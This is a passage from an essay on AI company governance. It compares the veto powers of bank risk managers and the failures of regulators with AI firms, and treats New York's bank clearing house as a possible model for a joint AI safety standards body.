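One counterexample is the bank Berg studied, which gave its risk managers the final say over more mortgages in 2009. As far as his study shows, no regulator forced it to. But the bank lost money when borrowers defaulted, so it had its own reason to keep the arrangement. An AI company has less reason to keep a costly veto that mainly protects outsiders. The 2026 stoppages also show that executives sometimes pause without an order, though most of these pauses followed public failures.

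Outside bodies can also fail to use their powers. The FSA raised HBOS's capital requirement and then withdrew the increase. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that Switzerland's regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years but had not used its strongest power when the bank collapsed in 2023. They concede that governance theory does not show that their own measures would work.

AI companies may be able to start before a law requires them to. thezvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint safety standards body by early 2027. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a precedent in which New York's banks supervised one another through a clearing house before the United States had a central bank. The clearing house examined members when rumors spread, published its findings, and suspended or expelled those that failed. An AI standards body would need a penalty that companies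 fear as much, because the member most likely to fail a review may also have the best model to sell.
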